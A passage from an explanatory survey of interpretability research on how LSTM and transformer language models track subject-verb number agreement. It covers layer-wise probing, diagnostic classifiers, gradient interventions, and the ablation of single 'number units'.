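|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.0 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| Parent | 81.9 | 81.3 | 87.2 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| Grandparent | 54.2 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 71.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 59.7 |

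From the first layer to the second, probe accuracy rises by under 3 points for part of speech, but by 16 for grandparent labels and 17 for great-grandparent labels. At the first layer, a probe for great-grandparent labels does barely better than always guessing the most frequent one. Depth therefore matters more for larger structures, even though accuracy peaks at the same layer for each type of label.

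In a second experiment, the probe was given the vectors of two words and predicted whether one depended directly on the other, as a subject does on its verb. Half the pairs were real dependencies and half matched a word with a random other word from the sentence, so guessing gave 50%. For the language model, accuracy was 62% on the input vectors, then 74%, 78%, 80% and 73% from the first layer to the fourth. The peak was one layer higher than for the labels of single words. These scores cover every kind of dependency, and subject-verb links are only a small part of the total.

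### What each word carries about the subject

The layer studies probed a vector for information about its own word or phrase. Klafka and Ettinger instead probed the vector of every word in a sentence for properties of the subject noun, and ran similar tests for the object and the verb.

The researchers used only sentences of the form "The lawyer questioned the judge". One probe predicted whether the subject was singular or plural. Another predicted its gender, using pairs such as "waiter" and "waitress". A third predicted whether it was animate, as in "The turtle betrayed the judge" and "The car betrayed the judge". Each task had 4,000 sentences for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers trained separate probes for each position in the sentence and repeated each training run 50 times.

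Klafka and Ettinger used stricter controls than the earlier tests on whole sentences. In the tests of number, they put every verb in the past tense, because a form like "questioned" is the same after "lawyer" and "lawyers". To check for other clues, they trained the same probes on GloVe vectors, which represent each word the same way in every context. These probes did well on the subject noun but no better than chance on any other word. A probe that succeeds on the network's vector for the verb or the object must therefore be using information that the network carried there from the subject.

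One study compared the second layer of ELMo with the final layers of two transformers, BERT and GPT. BERT uses the words on both sides of each word, while GPT uses only those before it. As expected, the probes could recover nothing about the subject from GPT's vector for the first "the", which came before the subject. From the subject onwards, they recovered number, gender and animacy almost perfectly, though accuracy fell slightly with distance from the subject.

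In ELMo, the probe could easily read the subject's number and animacy from all five words, though less easily from the object noun. For gender, it did poorly on the first "the" and on the subject noun itself, but well on the verb, the second "the" and the object. For example, it predicted the gender of "waitress" less accurately from ELMo's vector for "waitress" than from its vector for "judge" three words later.

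ELMo's right-to-left half reads the verb and the object before the subject, so any information about the subject's gender at those words must come from the left-to-right half, which is an ordinary recurrent language model. Whatever this half encodes about the subject at the verb must already have been somewhere in its vectors just after it read the subject. Gender was therefore in the network at that time step, but the probe could not read it well from the second layer's hidden state.

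The gender may be stored in the memory cell, if the output gate lets little of it through at the subject and more at the next word. It could also be in the first layer, but this is less likely because Klafka and Ettinger also tested the layer below in each model and found the same overall patterns. Or it may be in the second layer's hidden state in a form that their probe could not use. The hidden states alone are not enough to choose between these explanations, and Klafka and Ettinger did not probe the memory cells.

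Memory cells cannot be the general explanation, because GPT has none and showed a similar oddity. The subject's animacy was easier to read from GPT's vectors for the verb and the object than from its vector for the subject. BERT's results for gender were more intuitive, with almost perfect accuracy at the subject and only about 75% elsewhere. Although all three models had access to the same nouns, a property was not consistently most readable at the word it belongs to.

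To test whether distance explained some of the differences between words, Klafka and Ettinger lengthened the sentences, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". Most patterns held, including the weak encoding of gender in ELMo's vector for the subject noun. But subject number became markedly harder to decode from ELMo's vector for the object, while BERT's and GPT's object vectors still encoded it. The object comes after the verb, so this loss need not harm subject-verb agreement.

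The last test was to identify the subject noun from 30 candidates. With ELMo's vectors, accuracy was fairly good at the noun and slightly better at the verb, but dropped sharply at the object. The noun's number remained detectable for longer than its identity. An LSTM with limited memory would benefit from retaining only that "boys" is plural, since that affects the verb, although Klafka and Ettinger caution against strong conclusions about what causes such patterns.

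### Hierarchy or specialisation

Researchers have explained the differences between layers in recurrent networks in two ways. Some see a hierarchy of abstraction, in which the first layer encodes the forms of words, the next combines them into phrases, and the layers above add meaning and long-distance relations. Others think the upper layers adapt to the output the network has to produce, so information that does not help produce it fades near the top. Liu and colleagues favour the second explanation for LSTMs. They found that the first LSTM layer was consistently the most useful for predicting linguistic properties across 17 tasks, and that higher layers were more specific to the original training task.

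If layers form a strict hierarchy, simple properties should peak in lower layers and complex ones in higher layers of the same network. If layers specialise, all these properties should decline near the output unless the output requires them. The language model of Blevins and colleagues fits specialisation better on this point, since part of speech and great-grandparent labels peak together and then decline. Their dependency parser also fits, because grandparent and great-grandparent labels keep improving up to the top layer, where the network has to output syntax. The network that reproduced its English input fits too, since its profile declines steadily.

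A hierarchy, unlike specialisation, explains why the second layer of the language model added so much more for large structures than for small ones. Blevins and colleagues combine the two ideas, suggesting that the lower layers build up syntax and that information about word probabilities then replaces some of it near the top. Either idea could also explain the ELMo results, because a word's sense is more abstract than its part of speech and also helps to predict what comes next.

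An upper layer used to predict the next word can still encode the current one. In Belinkov and colleagues' English–German system, a probe on the decoder identified the part of speech of the current word in 94.3% of cases and that of the next word in only 53.6%. They inferred that the decoder predicts the next word mainly in its output layer. The comparison is uneven, since the current word is already known and the next one is often uncertain, but it suggests that the top hidden state encodes more than a prediction.

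The two readings are especially hard to separate for subject number. Just before the verb, "plural" is both an abstract property of a distant word and what the network needs to predict the next word, so under either reading a probe should be able to decode it from the top layer. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", number is of little use at "near", where the next word is "the". If the top hidden state adapts to the next word, number could be hard to decode at "near" and easier again at "car", just before the verb. A profile that pools all words would hide this change.

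### Layer profiles in transformers since 2024

Later comparisons of depth have moved almost entirely to transformers. In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) probed each layer using minimal pairs, sentences that differ in a small detail that makes one ungrammatical, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A logistic regression probe classified each sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical from the vector of its last token. The test had 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and six of the sets covered subject-verb agreement.

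He et al. included ELMo but reported only its best score on each phenomenon. It trailed GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer transformer, on word-form phenomena, which they take to include subject–verb agreement, and came close to it on syntax. Their findings about depth cover only GPT-2 XL. They left out 26 sets on which averaged GloVe vectors already scored above 0.9, and for each remaining set found the first layer that reached 99% of the best score. This took about 14 layers for syntax, 16 for word form and 20 for phenomena that combine syntax and meaning. Scores then declined slightly towards the top layer. Because the probe classified whole sentences, with the verb already included, it could have succeeded by detecting a mismatch without reading the subject's number directly.

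*Derivational Probing* (2025) traces how the parts of a sentence come together in BERT. It uses a structural probe, a learned linear map that tries to make the distance between two word vectors match the number of steps between the words in a dependency tree. From the mapped distances, an algorithm reconstructs the tree. If $S(\ell)$ is the share of correct links using the layers up to $\ell$, the expected layer is

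$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \,\left[S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\right]}{S(L) - S(0)}$$

The expected layer is an average of the layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer improves the score. If the score rises by 30 points at the first layer and 10 at the second, the expected layer is 1.25. Because the probe can always use the layers below, the measure shows where the score improves but reveals almost nothing about information that an upper layer discards. It avoids one ambiguity of ordinary profiles but cannot test whether layers specialise.

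In BERT, the links inside subject phrases had a lower expected layer than the links between the main verb and its dependents. BERT seems to assemble "the senators behind the architect" before attaching it to "avoid". In GPT-2, both kinds of link developed at about the same depth, so the order varies even among transformers.

The study also connects this timing with subject-verb agreement. On 1,000 pairs of sentences with a noun between subject and verb, the smaller version of BERT preferred the correct verb in 984 and the larger in 983. The smaller one tended to fail when it linked the main verb to its dependents unusually early, and the larger one when it did so unusually late. *Derivational Probing* suggests there is a best time in between. That suggestion needs more evidence, because it rests on only 16 and 17 failures and the two networks show opposite patterns.

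In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers and recorded where 56 probing studies found syntactic information most readable. The most common answer was the middle layers. The studies usually described the encoding there as stronger than elsewhere rather than exclusive to those layers. Graichen and colleagues add that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places. BERT accounts for 30% of all the results in their database.

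The review excluded recurrent networks, and its main result is hard to apply to them. Liu and colleagues had already found in 2019 that the most useful layers for their tasks were the middle ones in transformers but the first one in LSTMs. ELMo and the network of Gulordava and colleagues have only two recurrent layers each, so neither has a middle layer.

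## Following the subject's number through layers, components and words (2018)

Giulianelli and colleagues studied when each layer of Gulordava and colleagues' two-layer network encodes the subject's number, and whether the form of the encoding changes before the verb. A score averaged over all the words in a sentence cannot show either. They also changed the network's vectors mid-sentence to see whether its choice of verb would change. They used diagnostic classifiers, which Hupkes and colleagues had developed to study networks that do arithmetic.

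### Testing a hypothesis at every word

To use a diagnostic classifier, a researcher guesses which quantity the network tracks, works out what its value should be after each word, and trains a probe to predict those values from the network's vectors. High accuracy throughout the sentence supports the guess. Low accuracy suggests that the network tracks something else or stores the quantity in a form the probe cannot use.

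Hupkes and colleagues trained recurrent networks to solve sums such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )", reading one symbol at a time. A network could solve each bracket separately, storing the unfinished result from outside the bracket, or it could keep a running total, adding or subtracting each number as it was read. After the 3 in 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), a network using the first strategy should hold −1, the value of the innermost bracket, while one using the second should hold 6. The researchers trained linear probes to predict both sets of values from the hidden states of their best gated network, which had 15 units. On 5,000 sums of nine numbers, the correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the separate brackets.

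The running total did not fit perfectly. The probe's predictions changed slightly at every symbol, whereas a true running total changes only when a number arrives. The fit was also poor for sums with brackets that nest to the right, such as 1 − (2 − (3 − 4)). Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly follows the running-total strategy. The method can show which of two proposed strategies fits better, but it does not rule out a third that fits better than both.

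The hypothesis for agreement is simpler. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the network should hold "plural" from "boys" until the verb. The correct label is the same at every word, so any rise or fall in a probe's accuracy along the way must come from a change in the vectors.

### Probing both layers

Giulianelli and colleagues used 1,000 training sentences to fit ten pooled probes, one for each component in each layer. They then compared sentences in which the network assigned a higher probability to the correct verb with sentences in which it assigned a higher probability to the wrong one. These are the results for the hidden states.

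| Probe accuracy (%) | Network preferred the correct verb | Network preferred the wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, hidden state | 74 | 57 |
| Second layer, hidden state | 90 | 62 |

When the network got the verb right, the subject's number was much easier to read from the second layer than from the first. Part of speech, by contrast, was easier to read from the first layer in ELMo and in most of the two-layer translation encoders. Either hierarchy or specialisation could explain a high score for subject number in the top layer.

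The lower score does not mean that the first layer lacked the information, because everything the second layer received about "boys" came through the first. A pooled score of 74% could result from high accuracy at the subject and much lower accuracy on the words after it.

Both scores fell sharply when the network preferred the wrong verb. If singular and plural subjects were equally common, 57% is not far above guessing. Part of the fall in the second layer is expected, because that layer's hidden state feeds the output directly. If the vector just before the verb leads the network to prefer "greets", a probe is likely to classify it as singular too. A fall in accuracy several words earlier would reveal more about how the error arose, but finding one requires a separate probe for each word.

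### Training at one word and testing at another

Separate probes can show when the subject's number is readable, but not whether its encoding stays the same. One probe might score 90% at "boys" and another 90% at "car" while relying on entirely different units. To compare the encodings, Giulianelli and colleagues borrowed the temporal generalization matrix from neuroscience. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, had recommended it to test whether brain activity represents something in a stable or a changing form.

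Suppose the sentences all have the layout of "The boys near the car outside often greet the guy". If "boys" is position 0, the attractor "car" is position 3 and the verb is position 6. Giulianelli and colleagues used this spacing when they tracked the effects of their intervention. For one component, such as the second layer's memory cell, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the component's vectors at position 0 from many sentences and train a probe on them.
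2. Test this probe on new sentences at position 0, then at positions 1 to 6, without retraining it. The seven scores form the first row of the matrix.
3. Train a new probe at position 1 and test it at all seven positions to get the second row.
4. Repeat this for the remaining positions, which gives 49 scores in all.

The scores on the diagonal come from probes trained and tested at the same word, as in an ordinary probing study. A high score away from the diagonal means a probe trained at one word also separates singular from plural at another. If the network stores the number in one fixed form, every probe works at every word and the high scores fill a square, but if the form changes at every word, only the diagonal scores are high.

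King and Dehaene simulated several kinds of brain activity to show what the rest of the matrix adds to the diagonal. A steady signal, a chain of different signals, and a signal that disappears and returns all gave the same scores on the diagonal but different matrices. They found a chain in real brain recordings of people who heard four identical sounds and then either the same sound again or a different one. Classifiers could tell the two cases apart from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the last sound, but each classifier worked for only a short part of that period.

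Giulianelli and colleagues found that the LSTM encoded number in two forms. It used one around the subject, then changed to a second, which they called "deep" and which stayed fairly stable over the words between subject and verb. The encoding at the end of the sentence was again very different from that at the beginning.

This suggests that the network does more than preserve its first response to "boys". At the subject, the vectors may largely reflect the word the network has just read, while a few words later only the subject's number matters for the verb. The memory cell should also produce a stable form if its gates protect the number from other words, and Lakretz and colleagues later traced long-distance storage in the same network to individual units. The change of form also makes the pooled scores harder to interpret, since a pooled probe can fail to detect number at the subject even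 when a separate probe could detect it there.

Accuracy can exaggerate such changes. Suppose a probe trained at the subject gives singular sentences a score of −1 and plural ones a score of 1, with the boundary at 0. If every score is 3 higher at a later word, singular sentences get 2 and plural ones get 4. The probe now classifies every sentence as plural and its accuracy drops to 50%, although the two groups are as far apart as before. King and Dehaene therefore prefer the area under the curve, which here is the probability that a random plural sentence scores higher than a random singular one. In this example it stays at 100%. Low accuracy away from the diagonal may mean that the vectors have shifted as a group while number is still encoded in the same way.

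### Errors that begin at the subject

When the network preferred the wrong verb, its encoding of number seemed to be wrong near the beginning of the sentence, long before the verb. The network reads from left to right, so the attractor "car" cannot affect its vectors at the earlier subject, "boys". If the encoding is already poor at "boys", the cause must be that noun itself or the words before it. This was unexpected because attractors make agreement harder, so one would expect the network to store "plural" correctly at "boys" and then lose or overwrite it at "car".

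An attractor could still make matters worse, because a weak encoding of "plural" might be enough to produce the right verb in "the boys greet" but not when a singular noun comes between subject and verb. Low probe accuracy at the subject is also ambiguous. Accuracy of about 50% may mean that the encoding is weak or inconsistent, while accuracy well below 50% probably means that the network has stored the opposite number.

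### Changing the number in mid-sentence

If the error starts at the subject, correcting the vectors there might correct the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues ran the network up to and including the subject, then applied their trained probes to its hidden state and memory cell. They changed each vector slightly so that the probe's prediction moved towards the correct number. Then they ran the network on the rest of the sentence with its parameters unchanged.

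Ulmer (2019), in *Recoding latent sentence representations*, sets out the calculation. Let $p$ be the probe's probability that the subject is plural, and let $y$ be the correct label, 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The probe's error is the cross-entropy

$$L = -\,y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The gradient of $L$ with respect to the vector $h$ points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the intervention takes a step the opposite way:

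$$h' = h - \eta\, \nabla_h L$$

Training a network uses the same kind of step, but there it changes the parameters, whereas here it changes the vector for one sentence. Giulianelli and colleagues chose a step size $\eta$ of 0.5 by trial. For a logistic regression probe with weights $w$, the gradient is $(p - y)\,w$, which gives

$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

The vector therefore moves along the probe's own weights. The probe's score before it becomes a probability is $s = w \cdot h + b$, and the step changes it to

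$$s' = s + \eta\,(y - p)\,\lVert w \rVert^2$$

In an invented example, the subject is plural, so $y = 1$, and the probe's weights have a squared length of 4. If the score is −0.4, the probability of "plural" is 0.40 and the probe wrongly classifies the subject as singular. The step adds 0.5 × 0.60 × 4, or about 1.20, to the score. This raises the score to 0.80 and the probability to 0.69, so the probe now classifies the subject correctly.

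The step is larger when the error is larger. If the probe had already given "plural" a probability of 0.95, the same calculation would raise it only to about 0.955. If the probability had been 0.05, it would rise to about 0.26, and the probe would still classify the subject as singular. With these numbers, one step can correct a borderline encoding but not one that is clearly wrong.

### Effects on later words

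The intervention makes the probes more accurate at the subject by design. But Giulianelli and colleagues found that the improvement lasted over the following words and even grew for some components. Probes on the gates also improved, although the researchers had changed only the hidden state and the memory cell. The network's own computations had carried the change forward and spread it to other components.

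One of their examples begins "An official estimate issued in 2003", and the next word should be "suggests" rather than "suggest". Without the intervention, the network gave "suggests" a score of −5.753 and "suggest" a score of −5.698, so the wrong verb scored slightly higher. With the intervention, the scores were −5.691 and −6.436. If these are natural logarithms of probabilities, the correct verb went from slightly less likely than the wrong one to about twice as likely. Nearly all of this change came from the lower score for "suggest". The intervention hardly affected the scores for "issued", "in" and "2003", which changed by at most 0.025. On a small collection of sentences, the researchers also found no strong effect on how well the network predicted text in general.

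On the agreement test of Gulordava and colleagues, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense versions. Giulianelli and colleagues call this a very large effect, but on the 41 original sentences the gain is only three correct answers, from 32 to 35. The 369 nonsense sentences provide better evidence, with correct answers rising from 261 to 279, though they are variants of the same 41 sentences and so are not independent tests.

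### Does the network use what the probe found?

Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes had found features the network actually uses, rather than accidental patterns in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Their training method supports this conclusion, because the probes learned to predict number from the vectors without using the network's output. In 650 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically only about 0.04, so a step in an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to push many verbs the right way. The step along the probe's weights pushed many verbs the right way and left other words almost unaffected, so the network's later computations at least respond to the direction the probe found.

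However, the intervention used the correct number for every sentence. With that label, a simple program could always choose the right verb without a language model, so 85.4% does not measure how well the network handles agreement by itself. A more direct test of whether the network uses the encoded number would be to push the vectors towards the wrong number and see whether correct verbs become wrong.

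Ulmer tried to remove the need for labels by replacing the probe's error with other signals, such as the network's uncertainty about the next word, and applied the corrections during training as well as testing. This improved only slightly on an ordinary LSTM. Ulmer aimed to improve text prediction in general, so the result does not contradict the gains in agreement, but it gives no evidence that such corrections work as well without labels.

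Belinkov contrasts the conclusion of Giulianelli and colleagues with that of Elazar and colleagues, who erased properties from a model's vectors and found that a property can be easy to read even if removing it does little harm. Erasure tests whether the network needs information already in its vectors. Giulianelli and colleagues instead added information about number, which can help the network even if it normally relies on something else.

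Changing one property may also affect others. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this in the transformer BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They changed the encoding of the subject's number, then used independent probes to score, from 0 to 1, how completely it had changed and how well the encoding of the other noun's number was preserved. In BERT's final layer, three gradient methods scored between 0.73 and 0.89 for changing the subject's number, but only between 0.37 and 0.40 for preserving the other noun's. A linear method that moves a vector across the probe's boundary scored 1.00 and 0.72. Up to the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, however, the gradient methods gave a better balance between the two scores.

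These gradient methods used non-linear probes, so the scores do not apply directly to the LSTM. Giulianelli and colleagues intervened before the network had read the attractor, so they cannot have altered its encoding of the attractor's number at that point, but they could have altered other information about the subject. The intervention also cannot distinguish the subject's number from a plan to produce a singular or plural verb, because both have the same correct label.

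### Reaching the right verb by another route

Even a precise change that produces the right verb might work through a part of the network that normally plays no role in agreement. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this problem for activation patching, a related method that copies part of a vector from one run of a network into another. Its example is a network with three hidden units. Adapted to singular and plural subjects, the example has a first unit that is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but has no connection to the output. The second unit is always 0, but would affect the output with a weight of 2 if it became active. The third is also 1 or −1 and affects the output with a weight of 1, so it alone normally determines the output.

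For a singular subject, the three units are (−1, 0, −1) and the output is −1. Suppose a researcher copies in the plural value along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The units become (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, which means "plural". Changing the third unit to its plural value would give the same output, but here the effect came from the second unit, which never carries number in normal use. A step along a probe's weights changes many units at once and could have the same kind of effect. Researchers dispute whether real language models contain such dormant pathways, and Wu and colleagues challenged the interpretation of one reported case.

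An altered vector can also have side effects that change the output in one context but not in another, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows. The paper recommends that researchers report how far their altered vectors differ from natural ones and test them in several contexts. The small effect on general text in the LSTM is reassuring about other contexts, but it is little evidence of how close the altered vectors were to natural ones.

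A method could avoid the probe altogether. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, point out that a probe's boundary between singular and plural may not match the way the model itself encodes and uses number. They instead follow the gradient of the model's own preference for one verb over another. In the final layer, this gradient is simply

$$\nabla_h\,(\text{score of "are"} - \text{score of "is"}) = w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$$

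where the two vectors on the right are the model's output weights for the two verbs. Moving in this direction raises "are" relative to "is" whatever the vector encodes, even if it contains no information about the subject. The method is therefore well suited to controlling the verb, but in the final layer its success is weaker evidence about the encoding of number than a similar success with a probe that never used the output.

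A larger effect on the verb is not necessarily better evidence either. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that methods that learn which part of a vector to copy often change the output more than copying the whole vector does, mainly because their training rewards large effects. They recommend using the effect of copying the whole vector as a reference. In the LSTM, a researcher could replace the hidden states and memory cells of both layers after "the boy" with those after "the boys", let the network read "near the car", and measure how far its preference shifts from "greets" to "greet". If a step along the probe's weights shifted the preference further than this, the excess would come from the intervention, not from how the network normally carries the subject's number.

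## Single units that carry the subject's number (2019–2021)

Correcting a vector with a probe changes hundreds of its entries at once, so it cannot show how many of them the network needs for agreement. Lakretz and colleagues took the same two-layer network and removed its 1,300 units one at a time. A unit is one position in a layer, with its own entry in the hidden state, the memory cell and each gate. Two units in the second layer had a much larger effect on accuracy than any others. Removing the first reduced accuracy to about chance when a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb. Removing the second reduced it almost as much when the subject was singular and the intervening noun was plural.

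### Removing one unit at a time

Length, vocabulary and structure vary together in ordinary sentences. To separate their effects, Lakretz and colleagues generated seven kinds of sentence from short word lists, including 20 nouns, 15 verbs and 10 adverbs. The simplest kind was "the boy greets the guy". Some had adverbs between subject and verb, which add distance without adding a noun. Others had a name or a second noun there, as in "the boy near Pat" and "the boy near the car". They generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural.

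To ablate a unit, the researchers set its activation to zero at every word and then compared the probabilities of the two verb forms as usual. The table gives the main results, in percent. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Words before the verb | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys | 100 | – | – |
| the boy | 100 | – | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
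| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |

Removing unit 776 seriously harms verb agreement only when the subject is plural, and removing unit 988 does so only when the subject is singular. Lakretz and colleagues therefore called them the plural unit and the singular unit. Neither is essential when the verb directly follows the subject.

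Removing the plural unit reduced accuracy on Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing the singular unit had no similar effect. Researchers who used only ordinary text could easily have missed the singular unit.

### How a unit stores number

The researchers then recorded the gates and memory cells of both units, averaged over many sentences. The gates behaved almost exactly as agreement requires, letting the number in at the subject and blocking other words until the verb. The singular unit's input gate opens when the network reads a singular subject and stays shut for a plural one, when the plural unit's input gate opens instead.

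The one departure from the schedule is that the input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In "the school buses", for example, the second noun determines the verb's form, so closing the gate at "school" would be too early.

A small change in the forget gate matters over several words. Suppose the singular unit stores −0.9 at the subject, and three more words follow before the network has to predict the verb. With a forget gate of 1 and an input gate of 0, the cell still holds −0.9. With a forget gate of 0.8, it holds

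$$-0.9 \times 0.8^3 \approx -0.46$$

Both units store their number as a negative value and have negative output weights to verb forms of that number, so a negative activation raises the scores of those forms. Suppose the singular unit's weight is −1 for "greets" and 1 for "greet", and its output gate is fully open. A cell value of −0.9 gives a hidden state of tanh(−0.9), or about −0.72. This raises the score of "greets" by 0.72 and lowers that of "greet" by the same amount, which multiplies the odds of "greets" over "greet" by about 4.2. After the decay to −0.46, the factor is only about 2.4.

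These direct connections to the output help explain why both units are in the second layer, since the first layer can affect the choice of verb only through the second. The location also fits Giulianelli and colleagues' earlier finding that probes were more accurate in the second layer.

### Units that follow the latest noun

Since the network handles "the boys greet" without either unit, it must also encode number somewhere else. Lakretz and colleagues looked for this second encoding with a linear probe trained on the memory cells at the subject, leaving out the two number units. They tested the probe at every other word, as in the temporal generalization matrix. All the test sentences had nouns of opposite number, such as "the boy near the cars".

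The probe worked well up to the second "the". At the second noun, the area under its curve fell to about zero, meaning it ranked the sentences in almost exactly the wrong order. The rest of the network had switched from encoding the subject's number to encoding that of the latest noun, and in these sentences the two nouns always have opposite numbers.

The researchers found ten units in the second layer that behave this way and called them short-range units. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easier sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did. The network therefore has a fragile code for number spread over many units and a robust one concentrated in two units.

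An ordinary probe on the whole layer cannot distinguish these codes. For example, a layer might have eleven units that are each 1 for plural and −1 for singular. Ten short-range units hold the number of the latest noun, and one long-range unit holds the number of the subject. At "boys" all eleven agree, so a probe trained there might give each a weight of 1 and produce a score of 11. At "car", the short-range units contribute −10 and the long-range unit contributes 1, so the same probe produces −9 and outputs "singular", although the subject is plural.

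A new probe trained at "car", on sentences in which both nouns vary, would learn to rely on the one long-range unit and could again be right every time. Accuracy plotted by word would then stay at 100%, even though the information had gone from eleven units to one. That shift may be part of the change Giulianelli and colleagues observed in the form of the number encoding soon after the subject. The probe's weights don't reliably show which units carry the number either, because when several units carry the same information, many different sets of weights work equally well.

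Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units almost always carried the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb, and suggested that the short-range units had outweighed them. Giulianelli and colleagues had instead traced errors to a poor encoding at the subject itself. The two groups used different sentences, and the observation about long-range units was informal, so each explanation may account for some of the errors.

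### A unit that tracks the sentence structure

The number units can only work if their gates close and open at the right words, and those words depend on the sentence's structure. To find units that encode structure, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word, from the hidden states of all 1,300 units. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are", after the subject has ended.

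Depth tends to increase with a word's position, so a regression could predict depth from position alone. To avoid this, the researchers chose 4,033 words for which depth and position were unrelated. On new sentences, the regression accounted for 85% of the variation in depth (R² = 0.85).

A few units had unusually large weights in the regression. Removing them as a group hurt agreement across an attractor more than removing random groups of the same size did, although for "the boys near the car" the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). One of them, unit 1150, had a particularly clear pattern. Its activity rises between the main subject and its verb, then drops sharply, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between.

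Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong connections to the number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below. While unit 1150 is active, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which helps the number units keep their values. When its activity turns negative after the verb, the same weights push the gates the other way, and the number units can take in new values.

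This arrangement is more sophisticated than carrying forward the number of the first noun, a shortcut some researchers had proposed. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the network relies at least partly on sentence structure. But the harm they report came from removing all the syntax units together, and no unit other than 776 and 988 had a comparable effect when removed alone. The evidence for unit 1150 in particular is therefore its activity and connections.

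### Two subjects at once

A mechanism with so little storage should fail when a sentence requires it to track two subjects at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues tested this prediction in Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). They first had to establish that networks trained on Italian use a similar mechanism, so they studied the Italian model of Gulordava and colleagues and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting values.

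Storage of the subject's number was slightly less concentrated in Italian than in English, where removing one unit brought accuracy down to chance. In the original Italian network, unit 815 mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy on plural subjects with a singular attractor from 94% to 75%. The researchers then ranked the units of each network by their individual effects and removed the top one, then the top two, and so on. Average accuracy on these sentences fell to chance after two units were removed, and every network reached chance by the third.

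In 19 of the 20 networks, the memory cells and gates behaved much as they did in English. In seven of these, including the original, one unit stored both numbers, with opposite signs for singular and plural. The networks also had a few units for grammatical gender, which Italian adjectives must match. Removing three of these units lowered accuracy on gender agreement to near chance.

The crucial test used sentences such as "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The network has to keep the number of "boy" until "knows" while also keeping the number of "farmer" until "watches". If the long-range unit already holds the number of "boy", only the short-range units are left for "farmer", and "fathers" changes their values before "watches".

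As predicted, when the two subjects differed in number, the network got the inner verb wrong more than half the time, usually choosing the form that matched the outer subject. It did better than chance on the outer verb, although that verb is further from its subject. It also did better than chance on the inner verb when nothing separated that verb from its subject, as in "The son that the boy observes avoids", presumably because of the short-range units.

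The network had almost no trouble with two subjects in succession, as in "The boy says that the woman next to the son knows the dog". The long-range unit returned to about zero after "says" and then stored the number of "woman". The difficulty therefore comes from having to remember two subjects at the same time.

The researchers gave the same kinds of sentence to 61 Italian speakers, who had to spot wrong verb forms. Like the network, the speakers made more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones, but they remained slightly better than chance on the hardest sentences. The comparison is indirect because the speakers judged verbs they had read, while the network predicted upcoming verbs.

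The researchers predicted this specific failure from the way the units work, which strongly supports their account. The failure alone would be much weaker evidence. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) applied the two nested tests to transformers, which also scored below chance even though they have no memory cell to hold the outer subject.

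### Singular as the default

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, proposed that the same English network predicts a singular verb unless it has evidence for a plural one. On this account, the network treats singular and plural less symmetrically than its two units, one for each number, would suggest.

They reached this conclusion with contextual decomposition, a method that splits each hidden state into a part that comes from a chosen word or phrase, $\beta_t$, and a part that comes from everything else, $\gamma_t$. The scores for the next word then split in the same way:

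$$z_t = D h_t + b_d = D\beta_t + D\gamma_t + b_d$$

Here $D$ is the matrix of output weights and $b_d$ is a constant for each word in the vocabulary. If the chosen phrase is the subject, $D\beta_t$ is the subject's contribution to the score of each verb.

The split is hard to carry through the gates because they multiply the two parts together. Jumelet and colleagues expand each product into separate terms and decide which terms belong to the phrase. They count a term as the subject's if its content comes from the subject, even when a later word controls the gate. In "the boys near the car", for example, the plural information comes from "boys", although "car" may affect when it reaches the output.

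The method can also isolate the intercepts, the constants in the LSTM's equations that are the same for every sentence. Jumelet and colleagues used the sentences of Lakretz and colleagues to measure the percentage of cases in which the correct verb still scored higher when they counted only certain contributions.

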